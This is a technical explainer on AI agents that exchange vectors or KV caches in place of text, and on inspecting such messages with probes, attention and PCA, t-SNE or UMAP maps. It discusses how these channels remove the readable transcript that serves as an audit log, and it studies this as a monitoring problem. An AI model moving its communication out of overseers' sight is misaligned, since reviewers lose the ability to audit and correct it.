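# Inspecting Vector Messages Between AI Agents: t-SNE and UMAP Maps, Attention Analysis and Contrastive Probes

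## Vector messages and what it means to inspect them

A vector message is one or more lists of numbers that a program takes from inside one language model and feeds into another in place of text. The two models usually work as agents, each with its own role and instructions, on a job that developers have split into parts, such as planning and carrying out the plan. In most such systems the agents write to each other in ordinary language, so anyone with access to the log can read their messages. Since 2023 researchers have been building systems in which agents exchange vectors instead, which the literature calls latent communication. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey with a cut-off date of 15 July 2026, compares eighteen methods.

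Agents send vectors instead of text mostly because vectors are faster and can carry more detail. A sender that writes text has to produce it one token at a time, the receiver then has to process all of it again, and the wording may drop uncertainty and alternatives that the sender had computed. Vector messages leave no readable transcript, so inspecting them requires other tools. Researchers draw the messages as points on a two-dimensional map, measure how much of the receiver's attention goes to the message, train small classifiers to predict some property from it, or replace the message and see whether the receiver's answer changes.

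These tools measure different things. A message can contain a property such as urgency without the receiver using it, and much of the published evidence is only about whether the property is present.

### Tokens, layers, attention and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 150,000 entries. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of fixed length, in a table. That length, called the model's width, is 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and several thousand in larger ones.

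The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token, and each output vector is called a hidden state. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 30 layers therefore produces 3,000 hidden states. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

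Positions in the text influence each other through attention. For each position, a layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. An attention head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It converts the results into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the values. If q is the query, kᵢ is the key at position i and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, the weight on position i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d). Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

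The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds the keys and values for every token at every layer, which is all that attention uses from earlier tokens. A program can therefore copy the cache from one run to another and let the second run continue from a text it has never processed.

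Hidden states are harder to move because a model's lowest layer takes embeddings as input, and final-layer hidden states are quite different from embeddings. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that their average norm (vector length) in Qwen3-4B was about 140 times that of the input embeddings. Any method that feeds hidden states into the lowest layer has to deal with this mismatch.

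### Five ways to pass a vector message

The method closest to text comes from Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*. Their motivating case is a model that picks the token "9" where "6" was right. It had given "6" some probability, but the other agents in the debate only ever receive the "9". Their method, CIPHER, skips the pick. At each step it multiplies the embedding of every token in the vocabulary by that token's probability and adds up the results:

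message vector = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 for "9" and 0.4 for "6", the vector is 0.6 times the embedding of "9" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "6". The program feeds this vector back to the sender as the next input, repeats the process until the nearest token to a new vector is the end marker, and adds the whole sequence to the other agents' prompts. The agents must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. People can still roughly read a CIPHER message by looking up the nearest token to each vector. In the example, that lookup would most likely return "9" and lose the weight on "6", which is the kind of detail the method is meant to keep.

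Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, send far less, only a single vector, once. The sender and receiver each process their own prompt up to some layer. The sender's hidden state for its last token then replaces the receiver's hidden state for its own last token (or is added to it, or averaged with it), and the receiver continues processing. In one of their games, the sender's prompt places Alice at the Acropolis of Athens and the receiver has to name the country she is in. With two copies of LLaMA-3.2-3B, replacement at layer 26 gave 78% correct answers, compared with 69% for a text message and 0% without communication. Adding the vectors gave only 34%, perhaps because the sum is about twice as long as the vectors the receiver's next layer normally gets.

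In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to whole messages. In their system, Interlat, the sender writes a plan while the program records the last-layer hidden state behind each token, so a plan of L tokens becomes L vectors. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales these vectors, which then enter the receiver as if they were embeddings, between two marker tokens. Du and colleagues also train the receiver. They reward it for correct answers and for giving different output probabilities on a matched message (the one for the case at hand) and a mismatched one from another task. A further term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan, because it could otherwise earn the reward by producing odd, unhelpful tokens. The receiver is thus trained to be sensitive to the message, which matters for inspection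 because we can't assume that sensitivity in a method without training. In a later stage, they train a separate sender to produce messages as short as 8 vectors without writing any text.

Peng and colleagues show that the adapter needs no training, at least when both agents are copies of the same model. StateBridge takes the last 64 hidden states of the sender's message, rotates them towards the embeddings of the corresponding tokens, shrinks them to normal length and moves each slightly towards its nearest vocabulary entry.

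LatentMAS, from Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, passes KV caches. It has become a common starting point; *SkillMem* (2026), for one, uses it as its base system. In the version with four agents in a chain (planner, critic, refiner, solver) it works like this:

1. The planner processes the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache in the ordinary way.

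2. The program takes the final-layer hidden state at the last position, multiplies it by a fixed matrix that brings it back towards the range of input embeddings, and feeds it in as the next input. It repeats this for a set number of steps, up to 80 in the experiments. Nobody picks a token at any point.

3. The program copies the planner's cache at every layer and puts it in front of the critic's own cache at the same layer.

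4. The critic takes its own steps and hands on its cache, which now includes the planner's, and so on down the chain. Only the solver writes text.

The message the critic receives therefore includes the planner's entire prompt. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this explicit by splitting the cache an agent passes on into the part it inherited, the part from its prompt and the part from its reasoning steps. Someone who finds urgency in such a cache may only be detecting the word "urgent" in the prompt.

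Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that the receiver produces the same output from the cache as it would from taking in the earlier agent's outputs directly. The theorem doesn't show how much of the copied cache affects the receiver. Results also vary by model. Zou and colleagues report that the chain beat its text-writing counterpart by 2.8% on average across their benchmarks. But when Peng and colleagues ran LatentMAS on OLMo3-7B-Think, it scored 55.1% on average, against 73.9% for text.

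Copying a cache only works between models with matching layers. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduced a translator for models that differ in size or family. Both models process the same question, and the program matches up their tokens and pairs their layers from the top down. A trained network, the fuser, combines each pair of layer caches, and the program adds the result to the receiver's cache. A learned gate at each layer switches this addition on or off. The two models stay frozen while the fuser trains. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds per question, most of it spent generating the sender's text, while the cache exchange took 445 milliseconds.

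| Method | What crosses | Where it enters the receiver | Positions of its own? | What needs training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Probability-weighted embeddings, one per step | At the input, as part of the prompt | Yes | Nothing |
| Activation merging | One hidden state | At the last token of the receiver's prompt, partway up the stack | No | Nothing, or one linear map per pair of models |
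| Interlat | Last-layer hidden states, from hundreds down to 8 | At the input, between two markers | Yes | Adapter and receiver |
| LatentMAS | KV cache of all layers, prompt included | In front of the receiver's own cache | Yes | Nothing |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translation of the sender's KV cache | Added to the receiver's existing cache | No | Fuser |

Which tools a researcher can use depends on the fourth column. If the message has its own positions, the researcher can add up the attention weights the receiver gives them. Activation merging and Cache-to-Cache mix the message into positions that also hold the receiver's own prompt, so an attention weight on one of those positions covers both the message and the prompt.

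### What goes missing with the transcript

Liu observes that in a text system, the messages also serve as an audit log and a debugging tool. If the planner misread the question, a reviewer can see that in the log. With vector messages, the reviewer has the sender's prompt, the final answer, and a block of numbers in between.

How much is missing depends on the method. In StateBridge and the full-length form of Interlat, the sender writes its message out, and an operator could keep that text. But the receiver gets the hidden states behind the text and may respond to something the words leave out. The intermediate agents in LatentMAS write no text. Zou and colleagues added a useful debug mode that converts these agents' internal steps into words, but the words are a reconstruction that the next agent never received.

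Developers of these systems differ in how much this concerns them. Pham and colleagues remark that people do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debate. Ramesh and Li concede a trade-off between interpretability and preserving information, and suggest that one might translate a vector by looking at the beliefs it induces in the receiving agent.

It is hard to tell whether any of this matters outside the laboratory yet. The five methods come from research papers with benchmark experiments, and Du and colleagues describe theirs as a feasibility study. In explaining why the field has become practical, Liu cites open-weight models, better cache software and multi-agent frameworks, but no deployed product that uses vector messages. This is weak evidence that no such product exists, since a company that runs both agents on its own machines could use vector messages without announcing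 it. Using them between companies is harder, because all these methods need access to the inside of both models, which an ordinary commercial interface does not give, and the two agent protocols that Fu and colleagues mention, MCP and A2A, both carry text.

Vector messages also differ from the private codes that language models develop in *GlossoGen* (2026) and *When LLMs Develop Languages*. Agents write those codes in ordinary tokens, so they leave a transcript, even if it is hard to read.

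### How much a vector message can hold

Papers in this area often argue that text is a narrow channel. A message of K tokens from a vocabulary of V can take at most V^K forms, so it carries at most K × log₂ V bits. Peng and colleagues calculate that for K = 64 and V of about 150,000, each token carries at most 17.2 bits and the whole message at most about 1,100. If two different sets of hidden states lead to the same 64 tokens, the receiver cannot tell them apart.

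The bound is correct for a message of fixed length, but a sender can write a longer message. In one medical example from the same paper, the sender's full plan was 185 tokens long, which raises the bound to about 3,200 bits. Real text carries much less information than the bound allows, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish that no model would write.

The usual figure for a single hidden state is 40,000 bits. Du and colleagues repeat it from an earlier survey, next to 15 bits for a token. Liu's text calls it "raw representational capacity", which is fair, but a chart in the same survey labels it information content. The figure is a storage size, since a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits. Storing the same vector at 32 bits per number takes up 81,920 bits, but the message doesn't then contain twice as much information.

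A model with fixed weights computes the same hidden state every time it processes the same prompt, apart from small numerical noise, so the hidden state cannot vary more than the prompt does. A prompt of 20 tokens has at most about 344 bits of variety, and so does any hidden state that the model computes from it, whatever its size on disk. The vector can be useful to the receiver because it holds the result of a computation that the receiver would otherwise have to do itself or, if the sender is the more capable model, could not do at all.

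The same caution applies to the claim by Zou and colleagues that latent reasoning can be 235.7 times more efficient than text in Qwen3-4B, and 471.4 times in Qwen3-14B. They derive these numbers from a theorem about how long a text must be to express a series of hidden states without loss, under an assumption about how models represent concepts. The numbers grow in proportion to the width of the vectors. The speed-up they measured over text was about fourfold.

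Peng and colleagues note that what a continuous channel can effectively carry depends on numerical precision and on the receiver's ability to interpret the message. Interlat's results suggest that the useful part can be small, since messages of dozens or hundreds of vectors still performed competitively after compression to 8. We can therefore infer very little about a particular message from the channel's capacity, and have to inspect the message to find out what it contains.

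### Encoded, taken in, used

An invented example helps distinguish the possible findings. A hospital runs two agents. The triage agent processes what a patient has written and sends a vector message to the scheduling agent, which books an appointment. The scheduling agent has the calendar and the patient's name, but not the complaint. For simplicity, the message is a single hidden state from the triage agent's last layer. An adapter rescales the hidden state, which then occupies the first position in the scheduling agent's input.

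One patient writes about chest pain that started an hour ago, another about a mild ache that has been the same for months. The hospital would like to know whether the message carries this difference in urgency and whether the scheduler acts on it. That breaks down into three questions:

1. Does the message encode urgency? It does if someone who has only the vector can predict, for new patients, whether the case was urgent.

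2. Does the scheduler take the message in? It does if something in the scheduler's computation depends on what sits in that first position.

3. Does the scheduler use the urgency in the message? It does if changing the urgency, and as little else as possible, changes the booking.

The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell urgent messages from routine ones. The probe uses only the triage agent's vectors, so its accuracy would be the same with the scheduler switched off. Attention weights give some evidence of whether the scheduler takes the message in, although a head can give a position a lot of weight and pass on little from it. Use is the only one of the three whose test requires altering the message and running the scheduler again.

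Suppose the probe is right for 95 of 100 new patients, but swapping urgent messages for routine ones moves the appointment in only 3 of 100 cases. Then the message encodes urgency, but the scheduler barely uses it. This can happen because the triage agent's hidden state reflects many features of the complaint that its layers computed for the agent's own processing, and the scheduler may have learned to use only the medical department. It would then attend strongly to the message and book every patient with the right specialist, but give a patient with new chest pain the first free slot, even if that was three weeks away.

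A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent from the message. If the scheduler responds to a change in urgency, the message must encode urgency in some form, but possibly one that a simple classifier cannot detect. A hospital that relied on the probe alone would conclude that the message contains no information about urgency, even though the scheduler was using that information to make bookings.

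## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a map of messages

Suppose the hospital has saved 1,000 messages from its triage agent, each a vector of 2,560 numbers. Nobody can read such a vector, but a projection reduces it to two numbers, which serve as a position on a page. The hospital can then colour the points by urgency and see whether the urgent cases lie together. In their standard form, the three common methods (PCA, t-SNE and UMAP) place the points without using any labels such as urgency. They also don't involve the scheduling agent, so a map can only show what the messages encode.

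### Choices before drawing

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a guide to good practice, recommends deciding what a map is for before choosing a method. People usually map vector messages to learn about what the receiver gets, and knowing this helps them make four choices before projecting anything.

One choice is which layer to map. Interlat and activation merging take hidden states from a single known layer, but a researcher still has to decide whether to plot the vectors as they leave the sender or as they enter the receiver, because an adapter in between can change their arrangement. A KV cache covers every layer, so it allows dozens of maps. In most current models the stored keys also depend on the token's position, so messages of different lengths may separate on a map of keys for that reason alone.

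The token position matters because a hidden state reflects only its own token and earlier ones. The state at the start of a written plan contains nothing about how the plan ends, so the last position is a natural choice if only one is mapped. In LatentMAS, most cache positions may belong to the planner's prompt, so a map of the whole cache may mostly show the prompts. Mapping only the positions from the planner's latent steps reduces this problem, though those steps also attend to the prompt.

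One way to map a message of many vectors is to average them into a single point. Averaging is simple and works for messages of different lengths, but it discards the order of the vectors and can dilute a property that only a few of them carry. If urgency moves one vector out of 64 by a distance of 8, the average moves by only 0.125. The alternative is to plot every vector as its own point. The hospital would then have 64,000 points from 1,000 patients, and many neighbours on the map would just be consecutive steps of the same message.

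Finally, researchers can normalise the vectors by dividing each by its length. The squared distance between two normalised vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so only direction counts. Without this step, a few very long vectors can dominate the map. For example, final-layer hidden states are much longer than input embeddings, so a map of both would mostly show that difference. But normalising discards length, and length may matter to the receiver, which could be why adding hidden states worked badly for Ramesh and Li. Practice in other fields varies. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) used the cosine of the angle for word vectors and ordinary distance for images and cell measurements.

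### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) draws the messages along the two directions in which they differ most. The program first subtracts the average message m from every message. It then finds the direction u₁ along which the messages have the greatest variance, and the direction u₂ with the greatest remaining variance at right angles to u₁. A message x goes to the position

(u₁·(x − m), u₂·(x − m))

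In terms of linear algebra, u₁ and u₂ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the two largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. For vectors with d entries, the share of variance that the drawing explains is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

If the eigenvalues add up to 50 and the largest two are 9 and 4, a two-dimensional PCA map accounts for 26% of the variance. The other 74% lies in directions the map doesn't show.

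PCA is linear, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the message's entries, with the same weights for every message. A researcher can see from the weights which entries matter for an axis, and can add a new message to an old map without moving the other points. The same messages give the same map each time, except that an axis may come out mirrored and approximate solvers introduce small differences. PCA also never exaggerates a distance, so two messages 5 units apart on the map are at least 5 units apart in the full space. They may be much further apart, because the map leaves out the other directions.

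McInnes and colleagues recommend linear methods such as PCA over UMAP when interpretability is critical. But PCA ranks directions by variance, which is a poor guide to importance for our purposes. The triage agent's messages might vary most by medical department and complaint length, with urgency in a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance. Urgent and routine cases would then be thoroughly mixed on the map, even if a classifier using all 2,560 entries could separate them perfectly. PCA also concentrates on keeping dissimilar messages apart, whereas someone looking for groups mostly wants similar messages to stay together.

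### t-SNE: from distances to neighbours

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE). The method converts distances between points into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on a page so that the same pairs are neighbours there. It does not try to reproduce the distances themselves.

Imagine picking a neighbour for message i at random, with close messages much more likely than distant ones. t-SNE uses a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on xᵢ, so the probability of picking message j is

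p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all messages k other than i, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Suppose messages B, C and D are at squared distances of 1, 4 and 16 from message A, and 2σ² is 4. The exponentials are exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(−4) ≈ 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.17, gives probabilities of about 0.67 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.02 for D. D is four times as far from A as B is, but the probability of picking D is more than 40 times smaller than that of picking B. In a collection of thousands of messages, nearly all pairs have probabilities close to zero.

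Users don't set σ directly. They choose a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each message should have:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example it is about 1.01, so the perplexity is about 2, which fits with B and C having nearly all the probability. With 2σ² = 16, the probabilities would be 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, and the perplexity would be 2.8. With 2σ² = 1, B alone would get 95% of the probability, and the perplexity would be 1.2. For each message, the program searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity. Messages in crowded regions therefore get a small σᵢ and isolated messages get a large one, which is one reason the size of a group on the finished map is hard to interpret. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values of perplexity and used 40 in their experiments.

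The two directions of a pair usually disagree. D may be the twentieth-nearest message to A, while A is the nearest to D. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of messages n, so that all pairs together add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

In the example with n = 4, suppose that the probability of picking A from B is 0.5, and from D about 0.3. Then p for the pair A and B is (0.67 + 0.5)/8 ≈ 0.15, and for A and D it is (0.02 + 0.3)/8 ≈ 0.04. With this averaging, the pair probabilities for each message, even an outlier, add up to more than 1/(2n). If the program instead computed them from one Gaussian of fixed width, an isolated message would have tiny values with all others, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result.

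### t-SNE: from neighbours to a drawing

The program now needs a measure of closeness on the page. The method's predecessor, SNE, used another Gaussian, which leads to what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available space by 4 on a page but by 1,024 in ten dimensions, so a message in a high-dimensional space can have far more messages at a moderate distance than the page has room for. In ten dimensions, 11 messages can all be equally far from each other, but only three can on a page. With a Gaussian on the page, the many weak attractions between moderately distant messages pull everything into a ball in the middle.

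t-SNE instead uses a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly. If yᵢ is the position of message i on the page,

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (sum of w over all pairs)

Before the division, a similarity of 0.018 corresponds to a distance of 2 under SNE's Gaussian but 7.3 under the Student-t formula. t-SNE can therefore place moderately dissimilar messages far apart on the page without penalty, which leaves gaps between groups.

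The loss, which measures how badly the page reproduces the neighbours, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The t-SNE loss penalises some mistakes more than others. A pair of true neighbours that the map has separated, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds about 0.23 to the loss. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1 adds no direct penalty, but it raises the loss indirectly. The q values must add up to 1, so this pair leaves less probability for true neighbours. t-SNE therefore gives priority to keeping neighbours together.

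To reduce the loss, the program repeatedly moves each point against the gradient, which is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Each term acts like a spring between two points. If p is larger than q, the points are too far apart on the page and the spring pulls them together. If q is larger, it pushes them apart. For example, if A and B have p = 0.15 and are currently 2 apart on the page with q = 0.05, the spring pulls A towards B with a strength of 4 × 0.10 × 2/5 = 0.16.

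Multiplying out the bracket separates the two forces. The p part pulls neighbours together and is almost zero for all other pairs. The q part pushes all points apart, most strongly at short range. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020) shows that the balance between these forces explains much of how such maps look. Increasing the factor that multiplies the attraction, called exaggeration, tightens groups and eventually merges them. In the paper's experiments, stronger attraction was better at showing continuous change, and stronger repulsion was better at showing separate groups.

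The original t-SNE program starts from random positions very close to the centre and takes 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, it multiplies all the p values by 4 so that groups form early, while they can still move past each other. Newer versions use a factor of 12 for 250 steps. The loss has many local minima, so different random starts can give different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that quality varied little from run to run, but maps of similar quality can still arrange the points differently.

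There is good evidence that t-SNE keeps neighbours together, at least for images. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave each of 6,000 handwritten digits the label of its nearest neighbour. They got 5.75% wrong using all 784 pixel values, and 5.13% wrong using only the two coordinates from a variant of t-SNE. Digits are a fairly easy case because they have only about ten intrinsic dimensions, by their estimate. They warn that t-SNE may do worse on data with many more, and suggest running it on the output of a multi-layer network instead of on raw data. Hidden states are already the output of such a network, but a given set of messages may still have many intrinsic dimensions.

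### UMAP

McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology, but they also describe it as a graph method, which is easier to follow. UMAP links each message to its nearest neighbours, weights each link, and then arranges the messages on the map so that linked ones end up close together.

It begins by finding the k nearest neighbours of each message, where k is the setting n_neighbors. Next it rescales distances separately around each message. Let ρᵢ be the distance from message i to its nearest neighbour. The weight of the link from i to its neighbour j is

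v(j|i) = exp(−(d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

and the program picks σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. This rescaling reflects the theory's assumption that the data lie evenly on some curved surface, so that a sparse region is only sparse because we measure distance wrongly there.

For the same four messages, the distances from A are 1, 2 and 4. With k = 3, the weights have to add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, so σ ≈ 1.35, which gives weights of 1 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.11 for D. t-SNE's probabilities were 0.67, 0.32 and 0.02, so the ranking is the same but UMAP's weights fall off more gently. The weights don't have to add up to 1 because each one is the degree to which a link exists, which is what "fuzzy" means in descriptions of UMAP.

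UMAP merges the two directions of a link with the rule for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens:

vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) × v(i|j)

If the weight from A to D is 0.11 and the weight from D to A is 0.5, the merged link has a weight of about 0.56. If neither of two messages is among the other's k nearest neighbours, their link has a weight of 0.

On the page, UMAP measures closeness by

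wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

With a = b = 1 this is t-SNE's formula before division by the total. The program sets a and b to fit a curve that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then decays. According to the paper, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

C = Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

The first part pulls linked messages together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. The second part covers nearly every pair in the collection, which would be slow to compute, so the program uses a shortcut called negative sampling. It goes through the links, picks each with a probability equal to its weight, and pulls the two linked messages towards each other. For each link it picks, it also chooses some messages at random, five by default, and pushes one of the two linked messages away from them.

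The n_neighbors setting, 15 by default, affects a reader's conclusions more than UMAP's other main setting, min_dist. Small values of n_neighbors preserve fine detail but tend to break the data into many small pieces and can turn random noise into apparent structure. Large values show the broad layout but average out the detail. McInnes and colleagues describe min_dist, which controls how tightly points can pack, as essentially aesthetic. It is still worth reporting, because the empty space around a group on the map depends partly on it. They also advise caution with fewer than 500 data points, where UMAP's approximations can give poor maps, and many experiments with agents will produce fewer messages than that.

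Speed is rarely a good reason to choose UMAP over t-SNE for mapping messages, though people often choose it for that reason. In McInnes and colleagues' tests on 70,000 images of digits, UMAP took 87 seconds, one t-SNE program took 1,450 and a faster one took 292. On a set of 1,797 small images, closer in size to a typical collection of messages, UMAP took 9 seconds and t-SNE took 17.

### What UMAP optimises in practice

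The shortcut turns out to change the result. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out which loss the program minimises on average once it samples its repulsion. The attraction is the same as in the stated formula. But in place of 1 − vᵢⱼ, the repulsion has the weight

(dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n

where m is the number of random messages per pull and dᵢ is the sum of the link weights of message i, usually close to log₂ k. Each message only gets a handful of pushes per round, spread over the whole collection, so the push between any particular pair gets weaker as the collection grows. On a dataset of worm cells, the stated weight averaged 0.9999 and the actual weight was never above 0.0043. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) gives the same estimate in a simpler form, with the actual repulsion at about m log(k)/n of the stated amount.

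With so little repulsion, the program no longer aims for w = v. Damrich and Hamprecht show that the ideal similarity on the page becomes

v / (v + (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n)

which is 0 for unlinked messages and close to 1 for nearly all linked ones. Take 1,000 messages with the default settings, where the repulsive weight is about 0.02. The target for a link of weight 0.48 is then 0.96, and for a weak link of 0.11 it is 0.85. The careful grading of neighbours mostly disappears, and what remains is a list of who is linked to whom.

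They tested this by reversing the weights on the worm data, so that the most distant of the k neighbours got the strongest link. The map looked much the same, or even slightly better. In another test, they gave UMAP 1,000 points from a two-dimensional ring and used the true positions as the starting layout. An ideal method would have left the layout unchanged, but UMAP squeezed the band of the ring almost to a line.

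A UMAP map is still useful because it faithfully shows which messages are linked, but it isn't a reliable guide to how similar they are. Optimising the loss as stated would give a worse map. Damrich and Hamprecht report that when Böhm's group tried this, the points flew apart. How well the map preserves degrees of similarity also depends on the size of the collection. With 200 messages, the repulsive weight is about 0.1, so the same formula gives targets of 0.83 and 0.53 for links of 0.48 and 0.11, which preserves more of the difference between them. A UMAP map of 200 messages is therefore not fully comparable with one of 100,000 messages of the same kind, even at identical settings.

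The finding also means that UMAP is much closer to t-SNE than their derivations suggest. Böhm and colleagues found that UMAP's map of the 70,000 digits resembled a t-SNE map with about four times the normal attraction. Giving each point's 15 nearest neighbours equal weight, and all other points none, made little difference to either method's maps. So if a t-SNE map and a UMAP map of the same messages both show two groups, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both maps are drawn from nearly the same list of neighbours.

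### Where the points start

McInnes and colleagues claim, with some hedging, that UMAP captures more of the global structure (how groups lie relative to each other) than t-SNE does. Much of this difference seems to come from the starting positions. t-SNE traditionally starts from random positions, while UMAP starts from a spectral layout, which it computes from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the links and which already reflects the broad shape of the data. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP preserved global structure as badly as t-SNE when both started from random positions, and t-SNE did as well as UMAP when it started from a PCA layout.

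Later studies mostly support this. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) found that UMAP produces substantially and consistently worse maps from random starting positions, even with its other settings tuned. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) suggests this is because UMAP moves points one link at a time, which refines the local arrangement but can't create a global arrangement if the starting positions lack one.

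It is less clear whether PCA is a good enough start for UMAP. Böhm and colleagues saw no qualitative difference on their datasets between a PCA start and UMAP's default spectral start. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) gives examples where UMAP preserved the global structure from a spectral start but lost it from a PCA start. The researchers chose examples whose correct layout they already knew, and they expect problems mainly with non-linear structure. Nobody knows the correct layout of a set of messages, so it makes sense to try both.

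The starting positions may also explain part of UMAP's apparent advantage in stability. McInnes and colleagues mapped random samples from a million cell measurements and checked how well each map matched the map of the full set. UMAP with 5% of the data matched better than t-SNE did at any sample size. If their t-SNE runs started from random positions, as was usual, some of the instability came from those positions, and a researcher could remove it by using PCA to set them.

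### What to report with a map

To judge a map of messages made with any of the three methods, a reader needs to know at least the layer, the token positions, any averaging or normalisation, and the number of messages. Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP to remove noise and save time. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions this way, and Damrich and Hamprecht started from 100 for the worm cells. This is usually harmless, but McInnes and colleagues mention an image collection where PCA destroyed much of the structure, so the reader also needs to know how many dimensions PCA kept.

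Numerical settings can ruin a map as well. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) notes that too high a learning rate (step size) in t-SNE can spread the points almost evenly over a ball, which a reader could mistake for a lack of groups in the data. The software version also matters because defaults differ. McInnes and colleagues give UMAP's default a and b as about 1.93 and 0.79, whereas Böhm and colleagues give about 1.6 and 0.9.

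| Method | What the drawing preserves | Same map every time? | Settings to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | The two directions of greatest variance; distances on the page are never longer than the true ones | Yes, apart from mirrored axes and small solver differences | Share of variance on each axis, any rescaling of entries, solver |
| t-SNE | Which messages are close neighbours; the layout of groups only partly, and mainly with an informative start | Only with the same start, random seed and software | Perplexity, starting layout, random seed, exaggeration, learning rate, number of steps, any PCA beforehand, software version |
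| UMAP | Which messages are among each other's k nearest, with little grading in large collections; the layout of groups only partly, and mainly with an informative start | Only with the same start, random seed and software | n_neighbors, min_dist, distance measure, starting layout, random seed, number of rounds and of negative samples, any PCA beforehand, software version |

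## What maps of messages have shown and where they mislead

At least three papers on latent communication include maps of the vectors that their agents produce. Du and colleagues mapped Interlat's messages, and Zou and colleagues mapped the latent steps in LatentMAS. The most recent map is in *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where agents debate a question over several rounds and each message consists of six vectors for the reasoning and a short text with the answer.

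| System | What each point is | Size of the sample | Method | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyLaT | A latent vector from the final round of a debate | Apparently 180 vectors from each of five datasets | PCA | Dataset |
| Interlat | The average of the last-layer hidden states behind one written plan | 3,119 plans, before and after the adapter | PCA | Type of household task |
| LatentMAS | A vector from a latent step, or from a token written by a text-based version of the system | 300 medical questions, with 40 latent steps | Not named with the map | Latent or text |

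All three research groups present their maps as evidence that the vectors carry meaning. The HyLaT and Interlat maps show that messages about different tasks differ, but a language model's hidden states normally differ between tasks, whether or not another agent receives them.

### What else would produce these pictures

The HyLaT map has five compact, well-separated groups, one for each dataset. Mou and colleagues point out that the model never received dataset labels, and conclude that the latent channel organises information by semantic content rather than surface form.

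Hidden states can group by dataset without labels because they depend on the prompt, which contains the question. The five datasets (presumably the ones used in training) range from biomedical research to everyday social situations, and their questions differ in vocabulary, length and answer format. A single agent answering the same questions would probably produce similar groups. Mou and colleagues don't report this baseline, so we can't tell whether the groups have anything to do with communication. The map also can't show whether the groups reflect content or surface form, since both change from one dataset to the next. A better test would be to rewrite the questions from two datasets in the same format and see whether the groups remain.

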